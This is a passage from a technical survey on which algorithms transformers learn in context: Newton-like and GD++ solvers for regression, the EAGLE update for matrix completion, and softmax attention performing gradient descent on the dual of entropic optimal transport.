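If Newton's method starts from M₀ = ηI, its error after k iterations is (I − ηS) to the power 2ᵏ, which is exactly the error after 2ᵏ steps of gradient descent. Ten Newton iterations therefore reach the same error as 1,024 gradient steps. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S instead, which changes the initial error, but each iteration still squares it.

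They repeated the experiment of Garg and colleagues on the same kind of 12-layer network. To see what each layer had computed, they froze the network and trained a separate linear readout to predict the labels from that layer's activations. They collected the readout's prediction errors over a prompt into a vector and compared its direction with that of each solver's error vector after k iterations. They matched the layer to the k that gave the highest cosine similarity.

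From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer added about three Newton iterations:

| Layer | Best-matching Newton iteration | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.99 |

Gradient descent needed about 50 steps to match the transformer's layer 6, about 200 for layer 7 and several hundred for layer 8. After layer 9, the transformer had almost reached the least-squares solution. Transformers with 24 layers, with a single attention head per layer, or trained on slightly noisy labels also converged much faster than gradient descent. An LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time, did not improve from layer to layer.

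In the most informative test, Fu and colleagues used badly conditioned data. They gave half of the input directions 100 times the variance of the others and rotated these directions at random for each prompt. Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge on this data, but the transformer still solved the problems in 12 layers. Its last layers matched about 21 Newton iterations, as they had on well-conditioned data. Because the rotation changed with each prompt, no preconditioner stored in the weights could have achieved this.

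Fu and colleagues also prove that a transformer can run Newton's method. They note that Giannou and colleagues had built a looped transformer for it in 2023, using 13 layers per iteration. Their own construction needs only one. Each column stores Mₖxⱼ next to xⱼ, and attention forms

MₖSMₖxⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ (Mₖxᵢ)(xᵢ·Mₖxⱼ),

again a sum over the examples weighted by inner products. The feed-forward block helps to combine this with 2Mₖxⱼ. Three more layers set up M₀ and five read out the prediction, so k iterations take k + 8 layers. The construction replaces softmax with a simpler function and lets every column attend to every other, whereas in the trained network columns attend only to earlier ones.

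With 12 layers, this construction could run only four iterations, while the trained network matched about twenty. The construction proves that a transformer of moderate size can represent Newton's method, but the trained network must be doing something else.

### How GD++ can be as fast as Newton's method

At first sight, these findings contradict the earlier ones. But Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, prove that GD++ is itself a second-order method. With suitable values of η and γ, it reaches a relative error ε in a number of layers of order

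log κ + log log(1/ε),

where κ is the condition number of S. Newton's method has the same rate, while gradient descent needs on the order of κ log(1/ε) steps.

The proof uses all layers but the last to transform the inputs, with γ set to one third of the reciprocal of the largest eigenvalue. While the condition number is well above 1, each layer reduces it by at least a constant factor. Once it is 1 + δ with δ below 0.1, the next layer reduces it to at most 1 + 2δ², the same quadratic convergence as in Newton's method. After these layers, S is almost a multiple of the identity, so a single gradient step finds w.

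Applying this recipe to the two-feature example gives the following errors in the second weight. All three methods get the first weight right. The first update in the Newton column sets M₀ = I.

| Updates | Gradient descent, η = 1 | Newton | GD++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
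| 10 | 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.00001 |

Counting powers of S helps explain these speeds. Each estimate of w is a polynomial in S applied to the true w. A gradient step raises the highest power by one and a Newton iteration doubles it, as Fu and colleagues point out. GD++ triples it, because the new S equals (I − γS)S(I − γS). High powers allow a method to treat eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01 almost alike.

The theorem says that good values of η and γ exist, not that training finds them. The experiments of Vladymyrov and colleagues suggest that it does, at least on well-conditioned data. They compared linear attention networks that had unrestricted weights with networks restricted to the form of GD++:

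| Layers | Loss, GD++ form | Loss, unrestricted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.00010 | 0.00016 |
| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 6 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Up to the fifth layer, each additional layer reduces the loss by a larger factor than the one before, as a second-order method would. With four or more layers, the restricted networks do about as well as the unrestricted ones, so GD++ accounts for nearly all of the performance on this task.

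GD++ accounts for much less when the noise level varies from prompt to prompt. The best predictor then has to estimate the noise variance σ² and shrink w by multiplying it by roughly n/(n + σ²). GD++ cannot do this and applies the same compromise to all prompts. With noise levels between 0 and 5, seven layers of GD++ had an excess loss of 0.344, compared with 0.047 for unrestricted networks and 0.049 for ridge regression with a carefully tuned estimate of the noise.

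Vladymyrov and colleagues trace the improvement to two additional terms. One rescales the labels according to their overall size, which is larger when there is more noise. The other mixes labels into the inputs and acts somewhat like momentum, which carries part of earlier corrections into later ones. However complicated these updates become, each layer still holds an implied w and predicts a linear function of the query, so linear attention networks can fit only linear models.

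### What matching layers to iterations can decide

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. In a later version of their paper, Fu and colleagues cite the GD++ result as support for their claim. For squared error, S is the matrix of second derivatives, so GD++ uses curvature when it corrects its steps with S. Whether to call it an improved gradient descent or a second-order method is largely a matter of naming. Both groups find that deep trained transformers do better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer.

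Matching layers to iterations gives good evidence that the layers do not each take a fixed number of gradient descent steps. If every layer took one step, or even ten, the matching number of steps would grow linearly with depth, but it grows exponentially. Choosing the best match for each layer cannot hide this difference.

The layer-by-layer match is much weaker evidence for Newton's method in particular, because the number of BFGS steps that best matches each layer also grows linearly over the later layers. BFGS estimates curvature from successive gradients. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. The final predictions are even less help, because Newton's method, conjugate gradient and gradient descent all end at the least-squares solution. The errors in the transformer's final predictions have a cosine similarity of 0.994 with those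 of Newton's method, 0.994 with those of conjugate gradient and 0.987 with those of gradient descent. Conjugate gradient, which chooses its directions so that later steps do not undo earlier ones, can be distinguished only by its slower progress through the middle layers.

A match of three iterations per layer also does not mean that a layer performs three Newton updates. Newton's method works for any matrix, but training can tune each layer to the eigenvalues common in its problems and so save iterations. GD++ may explain the speed for the same reason, but Vladymyrov and colleagues prove their theorem for linear attention, while Fu and colleagues studied networks with softmax and feed-forward blocks. No paper in this exchange has shown that those networks transform their inputs as GD++ does.

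The separately trained readouts also share the weakness of probes, which can show that a layer contains some information but not that the model uses it. A causal intervention could give stronger evidence of which algorithm the model runs. GD++ stores transformed inputs in the columns, while the Newton construction keeps the original inputs next to Mₖxⱼ, so overwriting these quantities in the middle of a run should change the output in different ways.

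### Networks that repeat one layer

Training is easier to analyse in a looped transformer. Gatmiry and colleagues study one linear attention layer that runs L times with a single matrix A and leaves the inputs unchanged. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by I − SA, and the training loss becomes

E[ tr( (I − A^½ S A^½)^(2L) ) ].

If S equaled the covariance Σ in every prompt, A = Σ⁻¹ would make the loss zero. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the best A stays close to Σ⁻¹ when S varies, provided the prompts are long enough. They also allow the layer to feed the inputs directly into the labels, and show that the best network does not use this connection and instead runs exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent.

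For ten-dimensional inputs and two passes, the theorem's condition on prompt length works out to about 650 million examples. In experiments with five-dimensional inputs, A came close to Σ⁻¹ even with fewer examples than dimensions, so the requirement probably comes from the method of proof.

Their theorem about training covers inputs with Σ = I and keeps the direct connection from inputs to labels at zero. Gradient flow then brings the loss down close to its minimum. As with a single layer, the proof bounds the size of the gradient from below:

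‖gradient‖² ≥ (1/16) · loss^((2L−1)/L),

as long as the loss is not already very small. Training therefore cannot get stuck at a high loss. The exponent grows from 1 for a single pass towards 2 for many, so the gradient can become weaker at low losses and training can take longer. In the experiments, A did converge more slowly with more loops.

Because the layer cannot transform its inputs, these theorems do not cover second-order behaviour. First- and second-order methods differ on prompts with an unfamiliar covariance. If the variance in every direction is between ζ and 2 − ζ times its value in training, Gatmiry and colleagues bound the squared error by a quantity that shrinks roughly as (1 − ζ)^(2L). If a network trained on two features of scale 1 receives a prompt whose second feature has scale 0.1, then ζ is 0.01, and the bound on the error before squaring shrinks by only about 1% per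 pass, as with plain gradient descent at the start of this section. If a feature has more than twice its training variance, the error in that direction grows with each pass.

The theorems cover only the number of passes used in training. In experiments, networks trained with two or five passes kept improving when they ran for many more, both on prompts like those in training and on prompts with a different covariance. Gatmiry and colleagues list this as an open question. The formula for the loss may partly explain it. Raising the error to the power 2L puts most of the weight on the directions where it shrinks least or even grows. Training therefore favours an A that reduces the error in every direction, and repeating such a step keeps reducing it. Single-pass training does not favour such an A in this way, and the layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained for one pass diverged when they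 repeated it at full strength.

GD++ would gain less from extra passes through the same layer. With a fixed γ, each pass shrinks all the inputs further, so later gradient steps change w less and less.

### Writing the intermediate weights down

A transformer can also iterate by appending each intermediate result to its input, which is called chain of thought. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) analyse this in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*. Their one-layer linear transformer has to output w itself instead of a prediction for a query. It can take only one gradient step in a single pass, which is not enough to recover w. But if it writes its estimate into a new column of the input, the same layer can read that estimate along with the examples and take the next step.

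They prove that training on such chains produces multi-step gradient descent and that the trained network recovers w almost exactly. But the chains consist of the successive vectors that gradient descent produces, and the network is trained to predict the next one. This teaches it to imitate the solver, so it is not a case of emergence. By comparison, the looped network of Gatmiry and colleagues is given only the correct final answer, although its architecture restricts it to repeating one update.

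The architecture does not limit the length of the chain, so the network can in principle write more steps than it was trained on. Each step then starts from a vector that the network wrote itself, with any errors that vector contains. Gradient descent tolerates these errors because a step of suitable size shrinks them along with the rest of the distance to the solution.

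## Matrix completion under three computing limits: one shared update rule

The regression studies measured how well trained networks matched known solvers. In 2025, Lutz and colleagues instead used algorithm extraction to find the rule a linear attention network had learned, and only then looked for known methods that resembled it. They also restricted the network's computation in two ways to see whether the rule would change.

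### The missing corner of a matrix

The network has to complete a matrix made of four blocks,

[ A C ; B D ].

It receives A, B and C, with zeros in place of D, and training minimises the squared error of its answer for D. The matrix has low rank, which means that all its rows are combinations of a few basic ones. If A has the same rank as the whole matrix, the three visible blocks determine D exactly:

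D = B A⁺ C.

Here A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which equals the ordinary inverse when A has one. The same identity holds for any selection of rows and columns whose intersection has the same rank as the whole matrix, as *A Geometric View of Adaptive Cross Approximation via Exterior Algebra* (2026) sets out.

Linear regression is the case where D is a single number. The columns of A are the example inputs, B holds their labels, C is the query and D is its label, so this is the familiar prompt matrix, and BA⁺ is the least-squares w. When D is larger, each entry is a separate regression problem, with one row of B as the labels and one column of C as the query.

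When D is larger, the formula is known as Nyström completion, and it lets people fill in a large matrix without measuring or computing every entry. *Recovering Wasserstein Distance Matrices from Few Measurements* (2025) applies it to tables of distances. A contains the distances among a few chosen objects, C contains the distances from those objects to all the others, and B is the transpose of C. The formula estimates the distances among the other objects, which make up most of the table.

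Lutz and colleagues trained on about 20 million random matrices, in batches of 1,024. In their network each item is a row of the matrix, so attention compares rows:

Z ← Z + (Z Q Zᵀ ⊙ M) Z P.

The mask M multiplies the scores entry by entry and allows rows to draw only on the top rows, [A C].

The experiment had three conditions. In the unrestricted condition, Q and P can be any matrices. In the low-dimensional condition, Q is a product of two thin matrices with r columns each, where r is much smaller than n, the number of columns in A. P has a similar limit. Real transformers restrict their attention heads like this to save computation.

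In the distributed condition, each of several machines holds a different share of the columns of A and B, along with a copy of C and D. Each machine has one attention head, which can compute only with that machine's columns, and all the heads share weights. The researchers did not restrict the step that combines the heads, so the network could have learned to send all the data to every machine.

### Reading the rule off the weights

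One head per layer turned out to be enough (or one per machine). After setting to zero every weight smaller than 1.5 times the average absolute weight in its matrix, the researchers needed only two distinct values for Q and three for P, counting zero:

Q = [ α₁I 0 ; 0 0 ] and P = [ α₂I 0 ; 0 α₃I ].

The rest is multiplication. The top rows score one another by α₁AAᵀ, and the bottom rows score the top rows by α₁BAᵀ. The top rows pass on α₂A and α₃C. Multiplying scores by contents gives one correction for each block:

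A ← A − η AAᵀA
B ← B − η BAᵀA
C ← C − γ AAᵀC
D ← D + γ BAᵀC

with η = −α₁α₂ and γ = −α₁α₃, both positive after training. (Inside the network, the estimate of D builds up with its sign flipped.) The two constants change from layer to layer, but they follow a pattern: η is about 1/‖A‖², where ‖A‖ is the largest singular value of the current A, and γ is about 1.9 times η. Lutz and colleagues named this rule EAGLE. When D is a single number, it is the same update as GD++, with rows and columns exchanged.

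Simplifying the constants in this way reduces accuracy only slightly. With γ fixed at 1.92 times η, the squared prediction error averaged 0.00035, below the baseline error of about 0.001. The weights had the same pattern in ten training runs with different starting weights and data, and when the matrices contained a little noise.

The architecture accounts for part of this result. A linear attention layer is cubic in its input, so every correction has to be a sum of products of three blocks. The training matrices also came from a Gaussian distribution without preferred directions, which favours multiples of the identity. Training still had to find which products to keep and how large to make them. The rule is emergent because training included no instruction to solve equations.

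In the low-dimensional condition, the large blocks of Q and P resembled SSᵀ rather than a multiple of the identity, which their maximum rank of r rules out. S has r perpendicular columns pointing in random directions. Multiplying A by S combines A's n columns into r random mixtures, and the layer applies the EAGLE update to those. Numerical analysts call this random sketching and use it to shrink large problems.

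The evidence is weaker here. The eigenvalues and the distribution of entries match those of a random sketch, but the blocks of Q and P, which should be equal apart from sign and scale, differ by 28%. A trained layer also applies the same S to every prompt, while the extracted algorithm draws a new S at each iteration.

In the distributed condition, each machine applies the update to its own columns of A and B and sends out only its corrections to C and D, which the network averages. When a single number is missing, each message is about as long as one column of A, however many columns the machine holds. The network learned to send such short messages even though the training objective did not penalise communication.

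### How the update evens out A

A matrix stretches space by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. The EAGLE update leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value σ to

σ − ησ³.

As with the eigenvalues in GD++, the large ones shrink by the greatest proportion, and over many layers they all become nearly equal.

The two-feature regression problem that gradient descent solved slowly shows the effect. Let A be diagonal with singular values 1 and 0.1, let B be (1, 0.1), and let both entries of C be 1, so the correct value of D is 2. The table uses η = 1/(3‖A‖²) and γ = 1/‖A‖², the constants for which Lutz and colleagues prove convergence.

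| After layer | Larger singular value ÷ smaller | Estimate of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.64 |
| 8 | 1.002 | 1.993 |
| 9 | 1.000005 | 1.99998 |

The first layer computes the contribution of the large singular value correctly. The contribution of the small singular value becomes accurate only once A is better conditioned, and then almost immediately.

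If one rescales A after each layer so that its largest singular value is 1 again, the first line of the update becomes

A ← ½ (3I − AAᵀ) A.

This is the Newton–Schulz iteration, and it explains the two phases in the table. The first phase is slow because a small singular value grows by a factor of at most 1.5 per step relative to the largest. Convergence is faster in the second phase because the curve σ − σ³/3 is flat at σ = 1, so a small relative gap δ between two singular values near 1 shrinks to about 1.5δ². *The Polar Express* (2025) describes the same combination of quadratic convergence and a slow initial phase. Muon, an optimiser for training neural networks, uses the iteration to even out the singular values of each weight update, as *Dion3* (2026) explains.

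The name Newton–Schulz also covers X ← X(2I − AX), the iteration for matrix inverses that Fu and colleagues compared with transformers and that *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) analyses. Lutz and colleagues describe EAGLE as implicit matrix inversion, but its update matches the form that makes singular values equal, and the network never computes an inverse. It doesn't need one because, once all the singular values are equal, A⁺ is a multiple of Aᵀ and the product BAᵀC gives the answer directly.

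### The trained constants and the proven ones

In the trained network, η‖A‖² is about 1 and γ‖A‖² is about 1.9, while the convergence theorem uses 1/3 and 1. This looks like a serious mismatch, because with η‖A‖² = 1 the largest singular value would become zero in a single layer, and the network would lose any information about D in that direction.

The constants differ from the theorem's because the network, whose weights are fixed, cannot measure the norm of each new matrix. Lutz and colleagues found that the constants fit the largest norm in a training batch. For a matrix with 60% of that norm, the effective constants are 0.36 and 0.69, much closer to the theorem's values. Occasional spikes in the training loss are consistent with this, since they typically came from matrices with an unusually large norm.

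In tests of EAGLE on small problems, multiplying both constants by anything from 0.2 to 2, or changing their ratio by a factor in that range, also made little difference. Constants that work well for a fixed number of layers may not make the iteration converge in the limit. Muon, for example, uses a hand-tuned version of Newton–Schulz that multiplies small singular values by 3.4 per step instead of 1.5. But this version turns a singular value of 1 into about 0.7 and, as *PolarGrad* (2025) points out, never converges to the exact target.

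Still, the theorem covers EAGLE, not the trained network. EAGLE estimates ‖A‖ for each problem by repeatedly multiplying a vector by AAᵀ, and the trained layers have no corresponding step. EAGLE is therefore more general than the network it was extracted from. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) report that transformers trained on least squares are less accurate than standard numerical algorithms and work on a narrower range of problems.

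### Speed and cost

For the unrestricted case, Lutz and colleagues prove the second-order rate already known for GD++. Reaching an error ε takes on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) iterations, where κ is the condition number of A. Their theorem mainly extends that result to larger missing blocks. They give κ log(1/ε) iterations for conjugate gradients and κ² log(1/ε) for gradient descent. At κ = 10,000, they report that their method needs about 100 times fewer iterations than conjugate gradients.

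On one machine, though, EAGLE is not an obvious replacement for textbook solvers. Each EAGLE iteration multiplies whole matrices, whereas an iteration of conjugate gradients multiplies a matrix by a vector. For a 240 × 240 block, the size used in most of the tests, that is roughly 240 times as much arithmetic, which outweighs the saving in iterations. QR factorisation, a standard exact method, solves the whole problem with the same amount of arithmetic as a single EAGLE iteration, up to a constant factor.

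Splitting the data makes a better case for it, because there the bottleneck is communication, and neither QR nor conjugate gradients can run on such short messages. The main competitor is gradient descent, which sends messages of the same length and needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds. The number of EAGLE rounds is of order

log κ + (1/α) log(1/ε),

where κ is now the worst condition number on any machine and α measures how well the machines' columns together cover the direction that they cover least. The second-order speed is gone unless α = 1. Each machine can even out only its own columns, so an imbalance between machines remains. (The published formula for α divides by the number of machines, but the statement that α is 1 when the machines' columns are perpendicular fits only the undivided sum.)

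Sketching slows convergence by a factor of about n/r. Reducing r from 240 to 30 cut the time per iteration from 21 milliseconds to 5, but would require eight times as many iterations, so the total time would roughly double. EAGLE still compared well with other sketching methods. At κ = 10,000, it reached an error of 10⁻⁶ in about a third of the time that conjugate gradients with a random sketch needed.

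All of these results come from linear attention, which can multiply and add but not divide. Solving linear equations requires division, so a network that can't divide has to approximate division by iterating. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) studies a network that also has layer normalisation, which divides each row by its standard deviation. For a line with one slope and one intercept, the least-squares slope is the covariance of inputs and labels divided by the variance of the inputs. Hagiwara's construction puts the variance into two entries of a row as V and −V, next to much smaller entries that contain the covariance. The standard deviation of the row is then almost exactly proportional to V, so normalisation performs the division, and the network needs only two layers and no iteration.

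In an experiment, a network trained to output the least-squares estimate used this method. The result is narrow because training included a penalty that pushes weights towards zero and the problem had only one input variable. Still, it suggests that iteration may result from what linear attention leaves out. Softmax also matters. *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* describes a different conditioning rule, which the same group obtained from softmax attention using the symmetry interventions of Lutz and colleagues (2026).

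### Whether to call it gradient descent

Lutz and colleagues gave the update a new name because they object to calling it gradient descent. Gradient descent searches for a parameter, here the matrix W with B = WA, but the network was trained only on input and output blocks, with no indication that such a parameter exists. They also argue that earlier work treats conditioning as preparation for a gradient step, whereas the trained network does both in every layer and the conditioning contributes more than the gradient step.

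The second objection applies to the convergence proof by Vladymyrov and colleagues, which conditions the inputs first and takes one gradient step at the end. It does not apply to GD++ itself, which does both in each layer. In the example with singular values 1 and 0.1, the error after eight layers is 0.07 with a single gradient step at the end and 0.007 with a gradient step in every layer.

Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that every layer of a linear attention network holds an implied w, the missing parameter, whatever its weights are. This answers the objection, but it is weak support for gradient descent in particular because it is true even of untrained networks.

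Better support comes from the appendix of the EAGLE paper. There Lutz and colleagues derive a version of the algorithm that outputs W itself:

W ← W − γ (WA − B) Aᵀ,

with A and B updated as before. This is a gradient step on the squared error of WA − B, using the conditioned A and B of the current layer, and they show that multiplying W by the original C gives exactly EAGLE's estimate of D. On noisy data, EAGLE also shares a well-known property of gradient descent: stopping it early gives a more stable solution than running it to the end.

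The update rule can be accurately described as gradient descent on data that each layer reconditions, or as a Newton–Schulz loop that makes predictions as it runs. Both descriptions lead to the same four equations, so no measurement on the network could distinguish them. The rule cannot be plain gradient descent, because that would leave A unchanged.

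## Sorting and optimal transport: gradient descent on the dual problem

Linear algebra gives a formula for the answer to a regression or matrix completion problem, whereas the answer to a sorting problem is one of the n! possible orders of a list. Textbook methods find that order by comparing and swapping, but sorting can also be treated as a minimisation over continuous quantities. In 1991, Roger Brockett described a continuous dynamical system that sorts this way. *Provable Optimal Transport with Transformers* (Daneshmand, 2024) takes a similar approach with transformers, giving weights with which the layers run gradient descent.

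### Sorting as a matching problem

Optimal transport is the problem of matching two sets of n points, x₁ to xₙ and y₁ to yₙ, at the lowest total cost. Here the cost of matching xᵢ with yⱼ is the squared distance Cᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖². An n × n matrix P records the matching, with Pᵢⱼ equal to 1/n if xᵢ is matched with yⱼ and 0 otherwise. Every row and column of P then sums to 1/n, and the average cost per pair is Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ.

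Suppose the points are single numbers and the y's are already in increasing order. Since

(xᵢ − yⱼ)² = xᵢ² + yⱼ² − 2xᵢyⱼ,

and the squares add up to the same total in every matching, the cheapest matching is the one with the largest sum of products xᵢyⱼ. That is the matching that pairs the smallest x with the smallest y, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. (If any two pairs were crossed, swapping their partners would increase the sum.) So the optimal P sorts the list: n Σᵢ Pᵢⱼxᵢ is the j-th smallest of the x's. The y's only serve as numbered slots.

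Allowing fractional entries in P turns this into a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. Some minimum of a linear program lies at a corner of the permitted region, and the corners here are exactly the whole matchings, so the lowest cost stays the same. The problem is still awkwardly large, with n² unknowns.

### The entropy term and the dual problem

In 2013, Marco Cuturi proposed adding a term that rewards spreading the weight out:

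minimise Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + λ Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ.

The second sum is minus the entropy of P. A large λ blurs the matching, while a small λ leaves it nearly intact.

The advantage is that the solution now has an explicit form. Give each row constraint a price uᵢ and each column constraint a price vⱼ, and subtract each price times the violation of its constraint from the objective:

Σᵢⱼ PᵢⱼCᵢⱼ + λ Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ − Σᵢ uᵢ(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ − 1/n) − Σⱼ vⱼ(Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ − 1/n).

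For fixed prices, the derivative with respect to Pᵢⱼ is Cᵢⱼ + λ(log Pᵢⱼ + 1) − uᵢ − vⱼ. It is zero when Pᵢⱼ equals

Mᵢⱼ = exp((−Cᵢⱼ + uᵢ + vⱼ)/λ − 1).

Putting M back into the expression leaves a function of the prices alone. With its sign reversed, so that the best prices minimise it, this function is the dual objective:

L(u, v) = λ Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ − (1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ.

It has 2n unknowns instead of n², and it is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The gradient is also very simple:

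∂L/∂uᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ − 1/n and ∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ − 1/n.

Each component of the gradient is the gap between an actual row or column sum and the required one. If row i sums to less than required, gradient descent raises uᵢ, which makes every entry in that row larger.

The standard method for this problem is Sinkhorn's iteration. It closes the gaps in all the rows at once by rescaling each row to the right sum, which amounts to

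uᵢ ← uᵢ + λ log( (1/n) / Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ ).

Rescaling the rows changes the column sums, so the next half-step rescales the columns, which slightly changes the row sums, and so on. Each half-step minimises L exactly over one set of dual variables while the other stays fixed. Gradient descent instead updates both sets at once, taking only a partial step towards the minimum.

### One step by hand

Take x = (0.9, 0.2), y = (0, 1) and λ = 0.5. The costs are 0.81 and 0.01 for the first number and 0.04 and 0.64 for the second. With all prices at zero, M is:

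| | y = 0 | y = 1 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.9 | 0.073 | 0.361 | 0.433 |
| x = 0.2 | 0.340 | 0.102 | 0.442 |
| Column sum | 0.412 | 0.463 | |

Every sum should be 0.5, so all four prices have to rise. Daneshmand's step size for a price is γ divided by one plus the current sum of its row or column. With γ = 1, u₁ rises by 0.067/1.433 = 0.046, u₂ by 0.040, v₁ by 0.062 and v₂ by 0.025. The new M is:

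| | y = 0 | y = 1 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.416 | 0.507 |
| x = 0.2 | 0.417 | 0.117 | 0.533 |
| Column sum | 0.507 | 0.533 | |

The largest gap has fallen from 0.088 to 0.033. The sums are now slightly too big because the updates to the row and column dual variables both corrected the same shortfall. A full Sinkhorn iteration (rows, then columns) from the same start reduces the largest gap to 0.019.

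Both methods converge to a matrix with 0.401 in the two correct places and 0.099 in the others. The sorted list read from this matrix is (0.34, 0.76) instead of (0.2, 0.9), because λ = 0.5 blurs the matching a lot. With λ = 0.1, the list would be (0.201, 0.899).

### How a softmax layer takes the step

In the regression constructions, the label row doubled as the solver's working state. A list of points has no comparable place for u and v, so Daneshmand adds one. Each row of the prompt matrix holds one x and one y, followed by extra columns:

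| | xᵢ | yᵢ | ‖xᵢ‖² | ‖yᵢ‖² | Constants | uᵢ | vᵢ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 to n | xᵢ | yᵢ | ‖xᵢ‖² | ‖yᵢ‖² | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, −1/n | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every layer has two softmax attention heads. The first updates u. Its weights combine the columns so that the score between rows i and j is

(2xᵢ·yⱼ − ‖xᵢ‖² − ‖yⱼ‖² + uᵢ + vⱼ)/λ − 1,

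which is log Mᵢⱼ. The squared lengths are in the prompt because attention scores are products of entries from two rows, and the squared distance also contains terms that depend on one row only. The constants let those terms pass through a product unchanged. Softmax then exponentiates the scores, which turns them into the entries of M.

The extra row always gets a score of 0, which becomes 1 after exponentiation. Ordinary rows pass on the value 1 and the extra row passes on −1/n, so the head returns

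(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ − 1/n) / (Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ + 1).

The numerator is the gradient, and the denominator is the total that softmax divides by. In the example, the row for x = 0.9 gives attention weights of 0.051 and 0.252 to the two ordinary rows and 0.698 to the extra row. The head's output is 0.051 + 0.252 − 0.5 × 0.698 = −0.046, and the layer subtracts γ times this from u₁. Because of the normalisation, the step size differs from price to price, but it is always positive, so each price moves in the same direction as in gradient descent.

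The second head does the same for v with the roles of x and y exchanged, and the feed-forward blocks do nothing. Since none of the weights depend on n, one network works for lists of any length. If γ is constant, the weights are also the same in every layer, so the network is in effect a looped transformer.

The earlier cases use linear attention, but this construction needs the softmax. Daneshmand points out that standard attention still cannot carry out Sinkhorn's iteration directly. Sinkhorn's update to uᵢ contains the logarithm of a row sum, while a softmax head returns a weighted average.

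Softmax alone enforces one of the transport problem's two sets of constraints. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, proves that the attention weights of a single query are the exact solution of an entropy-regularised transport problem that fixes how much mass leaves the query but doesn't limit how much arrives at each key. The rows of an attention map therefore always have the right sum, but a single layer can still match every x to the same y.

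Other researchers have built the missing constraint into the architecture. According to *ESPFormer* (2025), Sander and colleagues' Sinkformer replaces softmax with Sinkhorn's iteration, so that the columns of each attention map also have equal sums. *FlashSinkhorn* (2026) lists the Sinkformer alongside Tay and colleagues' Sparse Sinkhorn Attention, which uses the same iteration to sort parts of the input before attending to them. Both designs have a built-in transport solver, whereas Daneshmand asks whether ordinary attention can solve transport problems without one.

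### What the error bound guarantees

Daneshmand proves that the attention maps of this network approach the regularised solution as the number of layers ℓ grows. The error measure compares the row and column factors of the two matrices on a logarithmic scale, ignoring a common multiple, so that 0 is a perfect match. In the 2024 paper, the bound on it is

36 n^(3/2) · e^(r/λ) · √r / (√ℓ (1 − η)),

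where r measures how far the starting point is from the solution and η, a number below 1, is the factor by which each Sinkhorn iteration is guaranteed to shrink the error. The published version, Daneshmand (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport*, states the simpler form √n · e^(1/λ)/√ℓ, up to a constant.

The square root of depth comes from a standard argument about gradient descent. With small enough steps, each step lowers L by an amount proportional to the squared gradient, and the total decrease in L is bounded. At least one of the first ℓ steps must therefore have a squared gradient of order 1/ℓ or less, which means gaps of order 1/√ℓ in the row and column sums. This guarantee holds for some layer up to ℓ, not necessarily the last. The second half of the proof shows that a matrix of the form M with small gaps must be close to the solution, because Sinkhorn's iteration,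 which the network itself never runs, would move the matrix only a short distance to reach it.

To guarantee an error of ε, the construction needs on the order of 1/ε² layers, so halving the error takes four times as many layers. Sinkhorn's iteration needs on the order of log(1/ε) steps. Daneshmand lists closing this gap as an open problem and suspects that it comes from a loose analysis rather than slow convergence by the network.

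The dependence on λ is much worse. Accurate sorting requires a small λ, and the bound grows exponentially as λ shrinks. The experiments use λ = 0.005 and up to 2,000 layers. At 2,000 layers, the simpler form of the bound for four numbers is 2e²⁰⁰/√2000, or about 3 × 10⁸⁵. Bringing it below 1 would take around 10¹⁷⁴ layers. The 2024 form is also too large to be useful, since the factor 1/(1 − η) alone is about 4 × 10⁴⁸ for four numbers spaced 0.25 apart.

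Increasing λ doesn't make the bound practical. With λ = 1, four such numbers and r = 1, it still takes more than 100 million layers to guarantee an error of 0.1, and at that λ the matching is too blurred to sort with. The proof also assumes a γ that shrinks exponentially as λ falls, while the experiments set it to 0.01. The theorem establishes that the method converges for every n, but it doesn't explain why a network of practical depth would sort well, and the evidence that one does is entirely experimental.

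### A network set by hand and a network that learned

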